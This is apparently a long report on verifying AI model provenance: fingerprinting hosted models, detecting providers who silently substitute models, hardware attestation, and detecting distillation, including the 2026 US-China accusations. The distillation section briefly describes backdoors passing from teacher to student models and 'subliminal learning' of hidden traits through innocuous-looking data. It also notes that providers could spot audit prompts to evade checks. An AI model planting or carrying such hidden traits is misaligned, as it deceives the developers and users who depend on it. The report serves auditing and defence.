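Well-chosen questions can identify a model with far fewer queries. LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, sends eight. Some ask about the model itself, such as "What's the size of your training set?" Models often invent the answers, but different versions tend to invent different ones, so even a false answer can help identify the version that gave it. A classifier trained on answers from 42 model versions named the right version over 95 per cent of the time, under varied system prompts and settings.

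In this mode the tool can only name one of the 42 models, so it will misidentify any other model. A second mode produces a numerical signature, which a checker can compare with a growing collection of signatures. Both modes are better at recognising a known version than at showing which model another was derived from. LLMmap can even distinguish two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ only in the length of text they accept.

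*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026; unrelated to the identity study of the same name) tests lineage more directly, with multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the suspected parent confidently gets wrong, choosing the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It then discards questions on which unrelated models often make the same mistake. A model that repeats many of the remaining errors is probably related to the suspected parent.

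In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched the parent on 10. On 40 random questions, the two models matched the parent on 32 and 21 respectively. Across 770 pairs, the method detected 87.8 per cent of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It requires the parent's token scores, which anyone can get for an open-weight model, but it needs only text from the suspected model.

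Other recent methods compare how a model's answers change when the prompt changes. *SetPrint* (2026) scored highest among the comparable methods it tested on LeaFBench, a shared benchmark. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), LeaFBench has 149 model instances built from seven base models by methods that include fine-tuning, merging and distillation. So a high score there doesn't show that a method can tell inherited weights from a distillation teacher's influence.

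Coarser evidence gives much weaker results. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the distributions of one-token answers from 165 hosted models. It assigned models to their documented families 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. This accuracy may be useful for deciding what to test next, but it is far too low to support an accusation.

### Georgia Tech's memory snapshots

ZEN traces a model from a snapshot of the physical memory of the machine that runs it, not from the model's outputs (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Zen*). Georgia Tech announced it as a tool for tracing "black-box" models, meaning those whose developer hasn't provided the files or the code. An investigator who has seized a drone could use ZEN, but a customer of a remote service could not.

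ZEN recovers the weights, layers and program code from the snapshot, then compares them with a library of known base models. In the researchers' drone example, the model's similarity to YOLOv5, an object-detection model, was 0.82 for weights and structure and 0.98 for code, with a combined score of 0.94. ZEN attributed all 21 test models correctly. However, a model trained from scratch with YOLOv5's software might also score well, because code counts towards the result. The investigator should compare the recovered weights separately before concluding that the model inherited YOLOv5's weights.

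### Image generators

Image generators have no next word to compare, so *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Ha, Ding and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) compares collections of images. Its system sends detailed prompts to the suspect model and uses a general-purpose vision program to turn each resulting image into a list of numbers. It then measures how far the distribution of those numbers is from the distribution for each base model in a reference pool. A statistical test determines whether the suspect was fine-tuned or trained from scratch and, if it was fine-tuned, identifies the likely parent.

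The researchers report high accuracy on seven widely used models and many derivatives, including when someone had edited the images or slightly altered the weights. Their released code and data, *Artifacts for: Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), contain 3,000 images for each of eight base models. The choice of candidate models matters, as the choice of controls does for text, because the system can't identify a parent model that isn't among the candidates.

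*CSF* (2026) shows that an ordinary image caption can make a fine-tuned model hard to match to its base by eye, and selects prompts that bring out the resemblance. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) doesn't need chosen prompts. From a single finished image, its classifier picked the right generator out of 25 in 98.9 per cent of cases. Grouping generators by the classifier's internal measurements also recovered their family relationships.

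### Which test to use

The error rates below come from different sets of models, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Amount of querying | Measured accuracy | Other models or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text | 500 to 3,000 prompts | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Candidate parent; very dependent on good controls |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token scores, or text with more effort | Usually millions of tokens | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for most fine-tunes | Ordered training data; an independent reference model |
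| Pasquini and colleagues | Text | 8 prompts | Over 95% for 42 known versions | Sample answers from every version |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text | 40 questions in four answer orders, in the illustration | 87.8% detection at 1% false alarms | Parent's token scores; unrelated models for choosing questions |
| Oygenblik and colleagues | Memory of the running machine | None | 21 of 21 models | Library of base models |
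| Ha and colleagues | Images | 3,000 images per base model in the released data | High, with no single figure | Pool of base models |

For a text model behind an ordinary service, the best first test is probably Zhang and colleagues' questions or Nikolić and colleagues' token count, with close siblings of the candidate included among the unrelated models used for comparison. The training-order test gives much stronger evidence, but it requires records of the training order.

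The measured accuracies for both starting methods apply when the supplier isn't trying to evade the test. A supplier who knew the questions could block them or change the answers, so a checker should keep the questions private and use new ones for any repeat test.

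## Checking that a hosted service runs the model it names

A customer can check a model's files thoroughly and still get answers from a different model, because a hosted service doesn't show which weights it runs. In model substitution, a provider names one model and serves another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely replacements: a smaller model from the same family, a more heavily quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. Most of these save the provider money. A provider may also reroute requests because the named model is overloaded, without intending to cheat anyone.

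A provider can replace all of a model's answers with another model's, or only some of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls partial replacement "dilution". Replacing one answer in ten saves less money than replacing them all but is much harder to detect.

### Changes after the purchase

A check made before purchase can't detect later changes to the service. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods and counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

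They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the published weights don't change. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. New hardware or software can also shift the log-probabilities, so some of the 37 may not have been model substitutions.

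*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog, which said that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had been redirected to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who missed the notice could go on requesting the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

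The 2026 method needs only text and uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness switched off, a model normally starts its reply with the same token every time, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences make the first token vary between the two. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts for 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, and they estimate that hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

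A customer can therefore record a baseline when first testing a service and run a fuller test if the replies shift. The baseline doesn't show that the provider was serving the right model to begin with.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

To test that, the customer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a standard one in statistics: deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their test has five steps:

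1. Choose a set of prompts. The researchers mostly used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Calculate the average for pairs from the trusted copy (A), pairs from the endpoint (B) and mixed pairs (C).
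4. Calculate A + B − 2C. This is a form of a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. Estimate how large a result chance alone would produce, for example by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and recalculating.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 8 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If an answer from the copy and one from the endpoint also match at 8 positions on average, the result is 8 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 0, and the test finds no difference. If they match at only 5, the result is 8 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 6, and the endpoint's answers are systematically different from the copy's.

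In simulations, the test had a median power (the share of real differences it detects) of 77 per cent against quantised and watermarked copies. It always detected a switch to a different model, except for some switches within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four, differed from Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

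A failed test does not show why a service differs from the model it names. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But its answers were also unusually similar to one another, which could happen if Perplexity ran the right model with a lower randomness setting.

### Partial substitution and honest variation

Cai and colleagues tried the same test on a provider that mixes genuine and substituted answers. When an 8-bit quantised copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected it only about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20 per cent even when the quantised copy wrote every answer. Gao and colleagues had found the test effective against 8-bit copies, so its performance seems to depend heavily on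 the set-up.

Other output tests did no better on quantisation. Text classifiers, which can usually tell different models apart, were right about half the time, the same as guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit copy 77.8 per cent. Such a swap may not matter to a customer who only wants good average answers, but it should matter to one who approved a particular file after safety testing.

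A provider can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Public benchmarks and questions such as "What model are you?" are the easiest to recognise, so checkers should use prompts that resemble their ordinary traffic.

Honest providers choose their own randomness settings, discourage repetition or add a system prompt, often without documenting it. These choices change the model's answers, so a strict test wrongly flags honest providers, while a more lenient one misses real substitutions.

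*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this for open-weight models. The checker runs each answer through the claimed weights and calculates

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where surprise is higher when the model considers the answer's tokens less likely. An honest change of settings tends to shift the scores of all the answers together. The method cancels most of that shift by finding the randomness setting at which the scores are centred on zero. Answers from a substitute model tend to remain surprising individually, so the method counts those with z above 3. It flags the endpoint if there are more of them than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

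The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 per cent on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. When one answer in ten was substituted, the method detected at least 69 per cent of cases with 200 requests in 13 of 16 test settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest configurations, detected no cases in the two settings where the researchers compared the methods.

However, the new method almost always missed one substitution. When the older Qwen3.6-27B, hosted on its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings, the method detected no cases at a 10 per cent substitution rate and 7 per cent of cases at a 25 per cent rate. When the same older model came from another host, the method detected it 69 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent rate.

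Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't run it themselves. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test a reseller by asking it five simple questions, such as requests to pick a random number, 50 times each. They compare the counts of each answer with 1,000 stored answers from the developer's own service, because models differ in which answers they give most often.

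For example, suppose the official model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the reseller's model picks it in 15 of 50. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from a shared distribution, gives a p-value of about 0.00003. The method combines the p-values from all five questions into one.

Miao and colleagues tested 240 combinations of claimed and substituted models, including current ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the four claimed models they studied in most detail, the verdict was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost at most 5 cents. These figures are for full substitution under fixed settings. Changing the genuine model's configuration could make it fail the audit, and a reseller could learn to recognise the audit's five fixed questions. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models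 get different facts wrong.

### Unofficial resellers

Resellers that don't document where their access comes from are a particular concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs. They are popular in countries where developers such as OpenAI don't sell access, and some charge less than the official price. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

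Researchers tested eight models at each of three services between September and December 2025, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. Eleven endpoints (46 per cent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

The team also built six endpoints, three serving the named model and three serving substitutes. LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 5 and 19 per cent. If all 24 endpoints served the models they named, a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would be expected to produce about one false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain the eleven that were flagged. The three services are not a random sample, so the result doesn't show how common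 substitution is among resellers generally.

LLMmap is less reliable at identifying the model that replaced the advertised one. At two resellers, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest, and a 9-billion-weight model of that generation could hardly do so well. The matches were loose, so the real substitute may have been a model missing from LLMmap's collection. The resellers may also have sent only some requests to a weaker model. Both endpoints' answers also differed from the official ones in Gao and colleagues' test, so something had probably changed, even if the substitute was not GLM-4-9B.

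A model that matched its advertised name could still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but there it answered only about 37 per cent of the medical exam questions in MedQA correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They recommend combining identity tests with a benchmark and repeating a few test questions daily or every few thousand requests.

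### Recomputing part of an answer

Replay checks test individual answers. A verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the claimed model, then checks whether the copy's calculations agree with the provider's. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all of a finished answer's tokens in parallel.

Even an honest provider can't be expected to produce an exact match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model, with randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs.

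*TOPLOC* (2025) checks which model a provider ran by approximately comparing the model's internal numbers. The provider records the largest values in the last hidden layer and their positions, and packs them into a proof of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and accepts small differences. The paper reports that the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision it tested, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold fails to catch smaller deviations such as quantisation.

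*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this method to check work from untrusted computers. Verification was up to 100 times faster than generation. The project could also check only a random sample of answers, because the computers' operators didn't know which answers it would choose and lost rewards if one failed.

This kind of proof doesn't show which model wrote the answer. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the claimed model, and send the resulting values. Those values would be correct even though the claimed model only processed text that another model had written.

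DiFR closes most of this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. The provider and verifier agree on a random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in sampling. For each possible token, both calculate

score = the model's raw score + temperature × random number,

and choose the token with the highest total. With the same weights, settings and seed, they should nearly always agree, and in tests over 98 per cent of tokens matched. If two tokens score 12.31 and 12.30 on the verifier's machine, a rounding difference could lead an honest provider to choose the lower one, so the method adds only 0.01 to the provider's error. A token that scores 3 points below the verifier's choice adds much more.

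The verifier averages these errors over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on different kinds of acceptable hardware. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit quantised copies from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from mixed hardware, because the verifier had to tolerate larger differences. If a provider won't share a seed, a customer can replay answers generated with randomness switched off, as the researchers did with several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B.

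### Hardware attestation

A provider can also run the model on a processor that produces a signed report of what it has loaded. This works as follows:

1. The provider loads the serving software and weights into a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other programs on the machine can't read or alter.
2. The system calculates hashes of the software and weights as it loads them. These hashes are called measurements.
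3. The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor puts it in a report with the measurements and signs the report with a private key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the hashes expected for the approved software and model.
5. The customer confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, using a connection key included in the report. Otherwise the provider could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

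The hardware often measures only the software that starts first, which then hashes the weights. Somebody therefore has to inspect that software to confirm that it uses the weights it hashed. Cai and colleagues say that customers need open-source serving software and a reliable source of expected hashes. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash of the weights without releasing them. If the provider quantises an open-weight model, somebody has to vouch for the new hash.

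Instead of trusting the provider's word, the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer, whoever inspected the software and whoever supplied the hashes. The protection must also withstand attacks by the provider, who has physical access to the machine.

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this kind of protection. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slowed Llama 3 8B on one H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by 3 per cent and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. For a busy service, getting the provider to adopt it is probably a bigger obstacle than speed.

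### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make it unnecessary to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that those weights gave a particular result. Producing these proofs is still far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove one token from Llama 2 7B. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 61 days. A 2024 system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds per token for the larger Llama 2 13B, or almost 19 days for an answer of the same length.

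### What each method requires of the provider

| Method | What the provider must agree to | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution tests (Gao and colleagues; Miao and colleagues) | Nothing | A trusted copy or official service | Partial substitution, recognisable prompts and changed settings |
| Scoring against the claimed weights (*API-TAIL*) | Nothing | The claimed weights | Can miss an older version of the same model |
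| Monitoring for changes (Chauvin and colleagues) | Nothing for the text-only version | An earlier baseline | Cannot show that the baseline was genuine |
| Replay with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Sharing the seed and exact settings | The claimed weights | Small changes are hard to detect across mixed hardware |
| Replay of internal values (*TOPLOC*) | Sending a proof with each answer | The claimed weights | Another model may have written the answer |
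| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips, inspectable software and signed reports | Expected hashes | Relies on the chip's security and manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Producing a proof for each answer | A trusted commitment to the weights | Takes days or weeks per answer |

A customer with no influence over the provider can use only the methods that need no agreement with it, plus replay with randomness switched off. A large customer choosing a host for an open-weight model can ask for a shared seed or attestation in the contract.

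All of these methods take the reference model or hash as given. If a host offers NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, attestation can show that it runs exactly the file NVIDIA published. A checker has to test the weights separately to confirm that the file descends from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. For a closed model, the trusted reference is usually the developer's own service, so even after a perfect match, the customer must still rely on the developer's account of how it made the model.

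## Models trained on another model's outputs

A developer can list every checkpoint a model descends from and still omit the model whose outputs it was trained on. With this kind of training, called distillation, the weights can come from one company and much of the ability from another. The distilled models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 are a well-documented case.

### How DeepSeek made the R1 distillations

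DeepSeek was turning its 671-billion-weight base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into R1 in several stages. After the first main round of reinforcement learning, it used the resulting checkpoint to write training examples. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the steps:

1. DeepSeek collected problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic.
2. The checkpoint wrote several solutions to each problem, including its reasoning.
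3. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. Where a simple rule couldn't check the answer, the company's chat model DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer.
4. DeepSeek removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
5. It added general examples, such as writing and translation, partly reused from V3's own training data.

| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
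|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| **Total** | **804,745** | **5,355** |

The whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek put the computing cost of creating its fine-tuning data at only $10,000.

It then fine-tuned six models on these examples, going through the set two or three times. Four came from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct).

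DeepSeek also trained V3-Base on the same examples, as a step towards the final R1. The teacher of the distilled models was therefore an earlier checkpoint rather than the finished R1.

### What a weight comparison would miss

A weight comparison should match DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and find no link to R1. It should also find no link between the distilled Llama model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although both learned from the same 804,745 examples. Both results would be correct about the weights, but they would not show that the models' style of reasoning came from R1.

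Chang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They used Cisco's weight-based score to find each model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. Qwen models made up 20.9 per cent of the neighbours of Nemotron models with Qwen weights, but none of the neighbours of those with Llama weights. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data. If some of the Llama-based models trained on that data, as Chang and colleagues note they may have, the score did not detect it.

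### Probabilities, written answers and scores

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*, training reduces

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)],

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the teacher continues "The surgeon washed her" with "hands" at 80 per cent, "face" at 15 and "instruments" at 5. The student learns all three figures from one sentence. The developer needs the teacher's full scores for this, and the simplest version also requires both models to have the same vocabulary.

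A student trained on written answers receives only the token the teacher chose, such as "hands", and gradually learns from many examples how likely the teacher was to choose other tokens. This method requires only text, which any tokenizer can split, so DeepSeek could use one set of examples to train both Llama and Qwen models. It also works when the teacher is a closed model that doesn't return token scores.

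A third approach uses the other model as a judge, whose preferences can shape the new model even if it never trains on text the judge wrote. To train R1 on general questions, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of candidate answers four times, in random order. It averaged the scores and kept the pairs whose averages differed by more than one point. DeepSeek then used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, whose scores guided R1's later training.

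### What a student can inherit

A student model can pick up its teacher's skills, style and mistakes from the teacher's text. It can also inherit harmful behavior. Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cheng and others in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student through distillation.

A model can pass traits to another model through text that appears unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this "subliminal learning". They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried a pattern specific to the shared starting weights.

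Only one of DeepSeek's two uses of its examples met that condition. DeepSeek built both R1 and the checkpoint that wrote most of the examples from V3-Base, so hidden traits could have passed to R1. The Qwen and Llama students started from other weights, so hidden traits probably didn't pass to them. They could still learn anything visible in the text, so filtering it is a more useful precaution for them.

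### Where Cisco draws the line

Cisco's Constitution counts formal distillation as a provenance link, but not training on synthetic data alone. The main argument for this rule is that links must be verifiable. Text from popular models is also all over the web, so counting any use of it would link most recent models to one another. Those links would be little help to a security team looking for an inherited flaw.

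However, the rule is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own principle that provenance concerns weights, because matching a teacher's probabilities transfers no weights either. The distinction can also depend on what the developer calls the process. If another team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same answers but called them synthetic data, its model might be almost identical to DeepSeek's, yet only DeepSeek's would count as linked to the teacher.

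Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data blurs the boundary and has committed to revising the Constitution as methods change. Until it is revised, a checker should record teachers and judges separately from models whose weights were reused, and note what each supplied. This keeps the information without treating a few thousand generated answers as equivalent to a copied checkpoint.

### Testing for a teacher

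The obvious test for distillation is to measure how predictable the suspected student finds each candidate teacher's text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that this often picks the wrong teacher, because some models write text that any model can predict easily. Their method instead measures what changed during training, so it also needs an earlier checkpoint of the student or a similar older model. It has four steps:

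1. Send the same public questions to every candidate teacher.
2. Calculate the student's average loss on each teacher's answers. A lower loss means that the student finds the text more predictable.
3. Calculate the earlier checkpoint's loss on the same answers.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the earlier checkpoint's. The teacher with the largest difference is the most likely one.

Here is an example with invented figures:

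| Candidate teacher | Earlier checkpoint's loss | Student's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Claude's text is slightly more predictable than R1's to the student, but this was also true for the earlier checkpoint. Training increased the predictability of R1's text much more, so the method identifies R1 as the teacher.

The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the researchers trained themselves. With ten candidates, it also identified R1 as the teacher of DeepSeek's six distilled models and of s1.1-32B, which another team trained on R1's outputs.

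These results assume that the true teacher is among the candidates. To check this, the method requires the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a fixed margin on two separate sets of questions. The researchers chose the margin using some models and tested it on others. They also removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the method would identify another model as the teacher.

| Test models | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused after removal |
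|---|---|---|
| New students of teachers used to set the margin | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Students of teachers not used to set the margin | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models trained on R1's text | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

All six misses in the first row involved Llama 3.3 70B, the only teacher in that group that isn't a reasoning model. The five wrong accusations in the second row are more worrying, because an investigator will often suspect a teacher for which nobody has calibrated the test. Every model in these trials had a teacher, so the table doesn't show how often the method would lead to a false accusation against a developer who used none.

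Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When the researchers gave the method only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. R1 shows its full reasoning, but many closed models show only a summary or nothing. The method is therefore likely to be weakest for the American models at the centre of most accusations. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused Chinese developers of distillation.

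A positive result also gives little idea of how much a student model learned from its teacher. In one experiment, the method identified the right teacher after only 32 training examples, so a positive result could hardly distinguish a small experiment from training on 800,000 examples.

Other tests need less access. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares only the current text of the student and the candidate teachers. It picked the documented teacher for every R1 descendant it examined, including models that other groups had trained further. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributed two students of GPT models to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. That method picks the best fit from a list of sources, so a match is weak evidence if the real teacher may not be on the list.

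### Planted and accidental traces

A provider can make detection easier by watermarking its model's text, which means slightly favouring certain tokens according to a secret rule. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias, and the provider can then test a suspect model for it. But Rawat and colleagues cite work showing that further training can often weaken or remove such watermarks, and a provider can't watermark text it has already sent out.

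Some models accidentally leave traces in their outputs. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, used unusual typographical characters more often than other models. Rawat and colleagues tested whether student models predicted o1's text better with those characters intact or replaced by plain codes. For four students trained on o1's answers, replacing the characters raised the loss by 0.057 to 0.073 relative to the reference model. For Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, the increase was 0.037. The difference is clear in this small experiment, but they treat the result as a clue, not proof.

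### Resemblance without deliberate copying

A model can resemble another even if its developer never queried the other model. DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately use synthetic data. It also found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

This complicates one of Rawat and colleagues' own findings, which ranked o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the list of possible teachers for R1. Their reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older than R1, so the comparison reflected everything DeepSeek had changed since then, including a new collection of web pages. The result is compatible with both deliberate distillation and DeepSeek's explanation.

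Their result for QwQ-32B is more informative because they could compare the model with a preview released four months earlier. R1 came out between the two versions and was clearly the best match for what had changed. That makes it plausible that Alibaba trained on R1's outputs, though the researchers describe all these findings as preliminary.

### The US accusations of 2026

Providers also have evidence in their own account records. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in an April memo to federal agencies.

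The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation in their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation, published on 8 September 2026. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The evidence they describe is mainly about access and traffic. They allege that the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, spread requests across several providers and used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. Records of access and traffic can show that a company collected a model's answers, but proving that the answers were used to train a particular model requires other evidence, such as training records or a test of the model itself.

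The list of models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. Neither could have been used to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The allegation could still be true of later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, but a checker shouldn't apply the whole list to the January model or its distillations.

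Published research gives more direct evidence for some Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models.

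Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations unfounded. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as common practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. In talks in July, Chinese officials had told US counterparts they were open to acting against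 intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, first in July. The ministry repeated the accusation in its September reply. NVIDIA's documented use of Qwen to generate training data supports the general claim that American companies train on Chinese models' outputs. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, while DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which contains no such restriction.

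## Searching for an unknown ancestor and reading the result

A direct comparison needs a suspected parent. Often there isn't one, because the supplier has declared no parent and the buyer has no reason to suspect one model more than another. The checker then has to compare the model with a catalogue of known models, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match.

### How a catalogue search works

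Cisco's Model Provenance Kit has a scan mode for this purpose. According to Cisco's documentation, a scan works as follows:

1. The tool fingerprints the unknown model, using its configuration, its tokenizer and the five weight signals.
2. It sets aside reference models of a very different size. The catalogue has four size bands (up to 1 billion weights, 1 to 10 billion, 10 to 40 billion, and above 40 billion), and the tool keeps the model's own band and any band next to it.
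3. It notes which of the remaining references have the same architecture or belong to the same family.
4. It scores each one and lists up to three of the best, provided they score at least 0.50.

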